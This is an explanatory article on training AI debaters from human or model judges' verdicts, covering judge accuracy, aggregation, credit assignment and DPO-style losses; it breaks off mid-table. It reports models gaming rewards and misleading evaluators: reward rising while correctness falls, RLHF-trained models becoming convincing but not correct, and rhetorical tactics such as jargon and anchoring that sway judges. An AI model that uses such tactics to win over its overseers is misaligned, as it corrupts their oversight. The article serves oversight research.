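# Training AI debaters from human judges' verdicts over repeated rounds: stability and when to stop

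## What debate training is and where human judges enter it

Debate training is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Two models argue before a judge, the judge decides who won, and the training algorithm rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers use debate because a person who could not answer a question, or check an answer given without argument, may still be able to tell which of two arguments holds up better against objections. Each round's verdicts change the debaters, which then produce the next round of debates.

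### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models through a debate game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater can only try to raise its own chance of winning. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, much as Go and chess programs had learned by playing themselves. After training, users need only the opening answer, because the purpose of the debate is to produce a training signal.

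Debate training depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who opens with a false answer should lose to an opponent who finds the flaw, and honest answers should win at equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can gain by changing strategy. Counting prime numbers illustrates how this could work. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after a modest number of halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice is therefore safe from refutation only if she opens with the true count, even though the judge could never have counted the primes.

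Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. With optimal play and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly enormous time. They call the theorem only an analogy. People are not algorithms, trained models do not play optimally, and whether lying is harder has to be tested in each setting.

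"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which involved neither language nor people. The judge was an image classifier, trained beforehand to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both declared their digit in advance, then took turns revealing single pixels. The winner was the player whose digit the classifier then scored higher. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%, so much of the benefit came from requiring that commitment.

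In this experiment, a search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the fixed classifier, and no debater was trained. The result is evidence about strong play before a weak, unchanging judge, but it doesn't show whether training would produce such play.

### One training round

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a ferry left port late because of fog or an engine fault. Two copies of one model debate the question, and both can read the ship's forty-page log, but the judge cannot. Debater A must argue for the engine fault and debater B for fog.

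In the opening turns, A quotes an entry about a failed fuel pump at 07:10, and B quotes an entry from 06:50 recording poor visibility. In the second pair of turns, A quotes another entry showing that the harbour lifted its fog restriction at 07:00, before the scheduled departure, while B repeats that visibility was poor. The judge reads the four speeches and decides for A with 80% confidence. The training algorithm turns this verdict into a reward for each speech, then adjusts the model's weights to make speeches like A's more probable and speeches like B's less probable. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of other questions. The updated model then debates a copy of itself on a new batch of questions to begin the second training round.

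The update doesn't take into account why the ferry was late. If B had won by falsely accusing A of inventing the fuel pump entry, the algorithm would have strengthened false accusations in the same way.

Assigning the sides, as in this example, is a common simplification. In the 2018 game the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In other set-ups, one debater is a proposer who offers an answer and the other is a critic who attacks it.

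### Who gives the verdicts

Debate training borrows most of its machinery from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model has seen ratings for only a limited range of outputs, the training objective usually includes a KL penalty. The model maximises

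reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The KL term is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π comes to favour outputs the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. When another model supplies the ratings in place of people, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

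The most direct arrangement for debate is live human judging, in which a person reads every training debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a plan of this kind pursued at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. If a human judge was 75% confident in answer A, debater A would earn a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Bowman said that the experiments then under way did not yet use human judges.

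Developers can also fit a judge model to a limited set of human verdicts and let it judge the training debates. The 2018 paper allowed for this because human time is expensive and judging a debate should be easier than conducting one, so a modest amount of data might be enough. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the proposal, also lists either humans or "models trained from sparse human judgements" as eventual judges. The clearest example is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. In consultancy, a single model or person argues to the judge without an opponent. The labels were the verdicts and stated confidences of human judges in two earlier studies. The fitted judge supplied every reward, and it never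 trained on a transcript from the debaters it was rewarding.

The arrangement that needs the least human input is a prompted judge model, which is given instructions but not trained on human verdicts on debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen throughout and judged each debate eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

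One early run fits none of these descriptions. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a judge model alongside the debaters. The judge was trained on the correct answers to the questions rather than on anyone's verdicts, so the method requires an answer key. The update mentions human judges only as a possible next step.

The number of verdicts needed explains much of the preference for model judges. In each of their two training rounds, Arnesen and colleagues drew on 1,252 questions, ran two debates on each, and branched every debate into four complete transcripts, which makes about 10,000 verdicts per round. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three to ten minutes for each model output. At that pace, 10,000 verdicts would take roughly 500 to 1,700 hours, and a debate may well take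 longer to read than a single answer. The fitted judge needed only one set of 1,611 labelled transcripts.

A large developer could pay for 1,700 hours. Speed is probably the harder constraint, because reinforcement learning updates the model many times in a run and each update has to wait for its verdicts. Tasks are also growing longer. In a blog post accompanying the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fast human judgement "hopelessly impractical" where one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They would have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, while a model gives the verdicts.

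*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. This limits how much a judge has to read for each verdict, but a training run would still need as many verdicts as before.

Replacing human judges with models also has drawbacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that human labels are expensive and often offline, meaning collected in advance, while machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. Models also don't necessarily respond to debates as people would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate made human judges more accurate, but its effect on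 model judges varied by model and was sometimes harmful. The study involved no training. It collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, which gives an idea of their relative cost.

As of early December 2026, no published run appears to have used verdicts from live human judges over several training rounds. In an October review of the field, Carro and colleagues list three recent studies that trained models through debate, by Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Wells and colleagues (2026). A model gave the verdicts in all three. The full loop described in 2018, in which human verdicts train new debaters that people then judge, is therefore still a proposal. The existing evidence about it comes from experiments in which people judged debaters that weren't learning, and from training runs that used non-human judges.

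### Why winning more is not the same as being right more

All this work uses two measurements. A debater's win rate is how often it beats given opponents, and judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. In the digit experiment, one player was honest by design, so its win rate equaled judge accuracy. When a single model argues both sides, the two measurements can differ.

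A toy calculation shows how a debater can become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Suppose a debater wins with probability σ(d + t) when it argues for the correct answer and σ(d − t) when it argues for the wrong one. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), d is the debater's lead in persuasive skill over its opponent, and t is the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. Set t = 1. If two debaters are equally skilled, judge accuracy is σ(1), or 73%. Now suppose training raises the model's skill until it leads an older checkpoint (a saved copy from earlier in training) by d = 2. Against that checkpoint, it wins 95% of debates when it is right and 73% when it is wrong, or 84% overall. But when it debates a copy of itself, d is zero again and judge accuracy is still 73%.

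In this model, accuracy changes only when training changes t. Learning to find decisive quotations should raise t, since the correct side usually has more of them. Confident phrasing helps both sides equally, so it leaves t unchanged. A trick that works best for the side that lacks evidence would lower t, even though the win rate could keep rising.

Arnesen and colleagues measured both win rate and judge accuracy, with their fitted judge model giving the verdicts. In a tournament among checkpoints, the win rate rose from 31% for the starting model to 67% for the fully trained one. Judge accuracy, measured with each model debating its own copy, rose by 4 percentage points. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the source text, which fits the idea that they had learned something useful to the judge. In consultancy, the judge sided with the starting consultant 36%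 of the time and with the trained one about 50% of the time, but was no more accurate with the trained one.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a prompted judge decided whether a proposer's final answer was correct, so the proposer's own accuracy is another quantity to track. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the share of its answers that were correct peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and largely stayed there.

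People are susceptible to the same effect. Wen and colleagues trained models by ordinary RLHF, without debate, and had time-limited human evaluators check the outputs. The models had become more convincing without becoming more correct. False positives, wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, increased by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a related result. Models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's beliefs behaved worse, which the paper attributes to the reward not distinguishing honest from dishonest persuasion. A debate verdict doesn't distinguish them either, unless the opponent exposes the dishonesty.

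The two measurements also require different information. Developers can calculate a win rate from any set of checkpoints and a judge, without knowing any correct answers. To measure judge accuracy, they need a probe set, meaning questions with known answers that they use for measurement but not for training. Kenton and colleagues could observe accuracy falling because mathematics problems have known answers, which they withheld from debate training. Most questions for which people want debate training have no known answers. A probe set for them has to consist of other questions whose answers can be checked, and its results are informative only to the extent that the judge makes similar errors on both kinds of question.

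## Collecting verdicts from human judges, and how often they are wrong

Before training debaters on human verdicts, a developer has to decide what to ask the judges. The simplest question is who won. This takes little effort to answer, but a lucky guess counts as much as a well-founded conviction. Most experiments therefore also ask judges how confident they are, which helps only if judges answer honestly and know how reliable they are.

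### Stated confidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a scoring rule to encourage honest reports. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns arguing and judging questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. At the end, the judge divided 100% between two possible answers and received the score

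log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. Leaving aside the charge for length, a judge who is really 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70%, but −1.35 by reporting 95%, because being wrong at 95% costs 4.3 points.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between two people and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which one person argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated its quotations.

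The judges' confidence reports were less reliable than their verdicts. In debates between people, judges who put at least 95% on an answer were right 88% of the time. In the GPT-4 debates, the average score was −1.20, whereas a judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The penalty for length accounts for less than 0.2 points of the −1.20. If the judges had put 78% on their preferred answer every time, they would have averaged about −0.76 before that penalty. They were sometimes very sure of the wrong answer, so a developer would have learned more from their choice of winner alone.

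In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the opposite problem, that judges of debates tended to be more accurate than they thought. Their 21 judges answered similar questions after reading debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which produced 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no arguments. They could report confidences only between 5% and 95%. Since judges can be overconfident or underconfident, a developer who wants to use confidence to set the size of a reward should first compare it with accuracy on a probe set.

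### Letting the judge abstain

Khan and colleagues also calculated how accurate the judges were when verdicts below 75% confidence were discarded. This left 65% of the questions, and on those the judges were right 94% of the time. But the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, so discarding them would lose a good deal of information.

The human experiment by Carro and colleagues produced weaker verdicts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about technologies that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs, with no source text to quote. Each online participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. Of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. About 21% switched from the false statement to the true one, while 4% switched the other way. Consultancy changed accuracy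 little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 57% to 73%.

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 57.6%. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so comparing the two groups' gains overstates debate's advantage. After the arguments, the groups differed by nine points, which could easily be chance in samples this small.

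More confident judges were still right more often. In a pool of debate judges from two conditions, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. The rest were right only about 56% of the time, so little would have been lost if they had abstained.

Abstention causes two other problems. Judges would abstain most on hard questions, so the debaters would get less training on the questions for which people want debate. And if an abstention counts as a draw, a losing debater has a reason to make the debate confusing.

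### Several judges and shared mistakes

Several people can judge the same debate, which removes some of their mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

With 25 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

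Now suppose judges reach the same 70% accuracy differently. In three quarters of debates, each judge is right 90% of the time. In the remaining quarter, the debater with the wrong answer uses jargon that impresses almost everyone, and each judge is right only 10% of the time. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right only about 75% of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise it above 75%, because more votes make the panel more reliably wrong in the jargon debates. Individual accuracy is the same in both situations, so to tell them apart, a developer has to check whether judges make their mistakes on the same probe questions.

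Khan and colleagues collected four to eight verdicts on each question and tried several rules for combining them. The best rule added up the judges' confidence in each answer, and it raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A majority vote of five independent judges, each 88% accurate, would be right about 98.6% of the time, so these judges' errors seem to have been mostly unrelated. The test had only 47 questions, though, so 98% means about one wrong answer. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected for the judges' mistakes or for weak performances by the debaters.

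After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after. The two rules differed by only two groups out of 72 after the debate, too few to favor either. In the conditions that supplied these votes, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. Voting can't help much when each judge is only slightly better than chance. Three independent judges of that accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the observed 62.5%.

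Discussion did not help either. When people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed why discussion can even lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and copies in the majority 8%, and minority copies changed more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

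Repeated votes from a single model have the same limit. Khan and colleagues gained four percentage points by taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, but further votes added nothing. The eight votes per debate in Kenton and colleagues' training run would likewise have averaged out the judge's random variation without changing its consistent preferences.

### Rhetoric that moves many judges the same way

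Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can push human judges in the same direction. They built 68 debates from four detective stories. In each, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. In 64 of the debates, they had a model rewrite one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches used jargon, padding with an extra supporting reason, logical fallacies, or anchoring (the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first). The manipulated side was right in half of these debates.

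Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulation shifted their choices toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected because it swayed judges, not the effect of typical speeches. That may be more relevant to debate training, which also selects for whatever wins, but no debater in this study learned the tactics itself.

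Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the tactic may have protected them, or judges who already doubted that side may have been quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The gap suggests a large advantage for the first speaker, but part of it could come from which suspects looked guiltier, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order in every version. A developer can easily avoid this problem by having both debaters write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, and showing their speeches in either order.

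### Choosing, training and paying the judges

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They ignored whether the verdicts were correct, since a developer using debate on hard questions wouldn't know the right answers. But people who share a bias also agree with one another, so selecting for agreement could remove the dissenters who make a panel useful.

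Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, ranked them on a leaderboard and showed them the correct answer after every debate. Skill varied a lot. The two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. Liu and colleagues gave judges a practice debate with feedback first, and paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. They excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the condition, and excluded about a quarter of their participants.

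In debate training, a developer could give judges feedback and accuracy bonuses only on questions with known answers, and these questions would have to be separate from the probe set.

Two of the studies recorded what went wrong when judges of debates chose the wrong answer:

| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts in debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
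| That debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge missed or misread something important | 38% | 25% |
| The judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one speech from each side | 25% | not possible |

A verdict could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%. A fixed or minimum length easily prevents early stopping. Asking judges to concentrate on evidence might help with inattention. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference may arise because careful readers are more likely to mention evidence.

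The most common fault in both studies was the debater's. This is mildly encouraging, because training should make debaters better at finding evidence, though it may help the side with the wrong answer just as much.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judges lacked | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 19 participants who also debated | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
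| Khan and colleagues | The story | 21 selected judges | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no arguments |
| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | 92 online participants, one debate each | 57.6% | 41.3% before the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | The detective story | 369 online participants, one debate each | 63% or 41%, depending on speaking order | None |

Verified quotations probably explain much of the difference. In the two older studies, a debater could settle many questions by finding the right passage, and the judge knew the passage was real. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a test with model judges, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Carro and colleagues' judges could not check either side's facts. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to invent facts, but the judge still had to work out what they implied.

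The judges also differed in experience and prior beliefs. Those in the older studies had practised on many debates and knew nothing about the stories beforehand. About half of Carro and colleagues' judges began with a false belief about the technology in question. Debate raised accuracy in this group from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong afterwards. Accuracy among the other judges rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

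Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with stronger prior beliefs by recruiting people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Across 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy, debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy in both groups, and it helped people with mainstream views more. No study has varied quotations, experience and prior belief one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

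Most model judges that read the same kind of debate as Carro and colleagues' human judges did not become more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think this is probably because the models' existing knowledge already covered many of the facts, so debate added little. Human judges gained more from debate on these questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than they were, even after its decline.

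### What human judges face from current models

The debaters in the older studies were people, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. Today's models are considerably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The models moved them 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

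The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

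These conversations had no opponent and concerned opinions, so they are better evidence about consultancy than about debate. An opponent could point out false claims, but the judge would then have to decide whom to believe about each one, and if a debater makes 37 claims, an opponent with limited space may not be able to answer them all. Word limits are an obvious precaution. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per speech, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100. A limit reduces the number of claims, but judges can still be swayed, since the model held to human length was as persuasive as the coached champions.

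### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a model judge, used in place of a human, anything it could not get from reading the answer alone. They used programming and visual logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution rather than an assigned one.

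The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the answer. Judges that read the critic's view scored within three points of the critic, and higher than they had from the answer alone. Most importantly for training, the share of incorrect solutions they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy.

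In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no meaningful advantage over the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised the debaters' claims. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says, before using debate for labels. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the size of the benefit depends on the instructions. In one pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

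Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first speech. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening speeches agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. One critique is therefore nearly as good as a full debate for labelling answers, and it is cheaper. But the experiment did not train any debaters, so later speeches might still be useful for training them, even if those speeches rarely change a verdict.

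## Turning verdicts into a reward for each speech

A judge gives one verdict on a whole debate, but the training algorithm has to make particular speeches more or less probable. In the ferry example, debater A spoke twice, and the judge chose A with 80% confidence. The judge may have based the verdict on the fuel pump entry in A's first speech or on the fog restriction in the second, and the verdict doesn't show which. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

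The simplest method is to give all of a debater's speeches the same reward. Over enough debates this works, because useful speeches appear in winning debates more often than useless ones. But it is slow, because a weak speech that follows a strong opening gets rewarded too. The training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* avoided this problem because each debater spoke only once. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, which measure skill from wins and losses, but judge accuracy was not strongly related to those ratings.

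In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters that each spoke twice. They used Llama 3 8B as the debater and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, both of which are now far behind current models. Their experiment is still the most fully documented case of researchers turning human verdicts into rewards for individual speeches.

### Fitting a judge to human verdicts

The debates were about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. GPT-4-Turbo could already judge such debates fairly accurately, but two faults made it a poor source of rewards.

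A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities, its answers were overconfident. If a judge reports 99% for nearly every winner, a decisive speech gets little more reward than a barely adequate one.

The other was sycophancy, the tendency of many chat models to agree with whoever is addressing them. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultant had trained against it, although consultants were right only half the time. Sycophancy matters less in debate, where the judge hears both sides. The researchers wanted a fair comparison, and a sycophantic judge would have biased it against consultancy.

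Fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts corrected both faults, although these labels were imperfect. Roughly one in ten may have been wrong, because nobody corrected the judges' mistakes. Some consultancy transcripts also contained only the first speech but were paired with the verdict the human judge gave after the third. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was still more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy.

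The fitted judge wrote a debater's name followed by a percentage. The researchers ignored the percentage and used the probability the judge gave each name as it wrote its answer, because those probabilities were better calibrated.

That choice depended on the fine-tuning. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports the opposite for judges that were only prompted. On 490 pairs of answers, stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 12 percentage points, and token probabilities by 27. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found token probabilities above 0.999 when judges answered in a structured format. With three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

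A newer option is to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a linear regression that uses these activations to predict whether a verdict is correct. Fitting the regression requires verdicts on checkable questions outside the probe set.

### Branching one debate into four

To find out what each speech contributed, Arnesen and colleagues had one debater, the target, write alternative speeches and compared how the resulting debates ended. The target wrote two openings and the opponent wrote one, which made two versions of the debate. In each version, the target then wrote two second speeches and the opponent wrote one, so the judge read four complete transcripts.

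Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that begin with X, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the two that begin with Y. Each of the target's second speeches appears in only one transcript, so its score is the judge's confidence in that transcript. Each opening appears in two, so its score is the average of the two confidences, which is 0.7 for X and 0.5 for Y. The four verdicts therefore give three comparisons, one between X and Y, one between the two second speeches that follow X, and one between the two that follow Y.

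Both speeches in a comparison defend the same answer after the same earlier speeches. A debater defending a hopeless answer might score 0.15 with one speech and 0.05 with another, and the algorithm can still learn that the first was better. If it used only wins and losses, it would count both as losses.

The weakness is that the scores are noisy. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that luck in the later speeches moves the final confidence by a standard deviation of 0.15. Each opening's score averages two such results, so the difference between two openings' scores also has a standard deviation of 0.15. If X is really better than Y by 0.05, the scores will put them in the wrong order about 37% of the time. These errors average out over thousands of pairs if they are random.

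Kenton and colleagues used a related method in 2026. For each question, they picked one speech in the debate at random and generated everything before it once. They then sampled several versions of that speech, continued the debate from each version to a verdict, and trained only on that speech. This uses a similar number of verdicts per comparison to branching at every speech. Branching at every speech averages over several endings for early speeches, while this method uses a single ending for every version and leaves more of the budget for other questions.

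Another approach is to train a second network to predict an episode's outcome partway through. *VETTA* (2026) applies this to AI agents that work over many steps. One small network estimates the value of each response and of each token within it, so the algorithm can credit a response that improves the predicted outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also covers methods in which a model judge scores every step. Either approach could work for debate and would require fewer human verdicts. But a model judge that scores each speech separately would reward speeches that look good before the opponent has had a chance to expose their flaws.

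### From scores to a training signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs labeled by which one is better. Arnesen and colleagues adapted it to also use how much better that output is.

Let y₀ and y₁ be the two speeches and r(y) the score of a speech. The scores set a target preference

P = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁)),

where σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and γ is a scale that the developer chooses. The researchers used γ = 7 for debate. For openings X and Y, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If the scores were 0.51 and 0.50, it would be about 0.52.

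The debater's current preference between the speeches is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))]).

The prompt x contains everything the debater is given, including the story, its assigned answer and the earlier speeches. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training produces speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The coefficient β, set to 0.5, serves as the KL penalty. When training starts from the reference model, the two models initially assign the same probability to every speech, so P_θ is 0.5 for every pair.

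Training then minimises

L = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) − α log π_θ(y_w).

The terms containing P are the cross-entropy between the target and the current preference, which is smallest when the two are equal. In the last term, y_w is the higher-scoring speech and α is a small weight, 0.005. Without this term, the model could match the target by making both speeches less probable, as long as the worse one's probability fell further. The published formula has +απ_θ(y_w) instead, but minimising that would make the better speech less likely, so the version here is presumably what the researchers intended.

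For X and Y, the cross-entropy is smallest when the bracket in P_θ equals 2.8. Training has then made X about 16 times as likely relative to Y as it was under the reference model, and this pair stops changing the model. Ordinary DPO sets P to 1, which no finite change can reach, so even a trivial difference keeps changing the model.

The soft target also limits the effect of trivial score differences at the start of training. Each pair's gradient is scaled by P − P_θ. When P_θ is 0.5, this factor is 0.30 for scores of 0.7 and 0.5 but only 0.02 for scores of 0.51 and 0.50, whereas ordinary DPO would use 0.5 for both pairs. The benefit depends on the judge's calibration, since an overconfident judge exaggerates small differences.

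### Which number to reward

A developer still has to decide how to turn the judge's confidence C into r. Arnesen and colleagues tried C itself, its logarithm log C, and its log-odds (or logit), log(C/(1 − C)). They also tried ordinary DPO, which records only which speech did better. The table shows the target preference each gives for three pairs of confidences, with γ set so that the three graded rewards give the same target for the first pair.

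| Reward | 0.70 against 0.50 | 0.99 against 0.90 | 0.20 against 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Log of confidence | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
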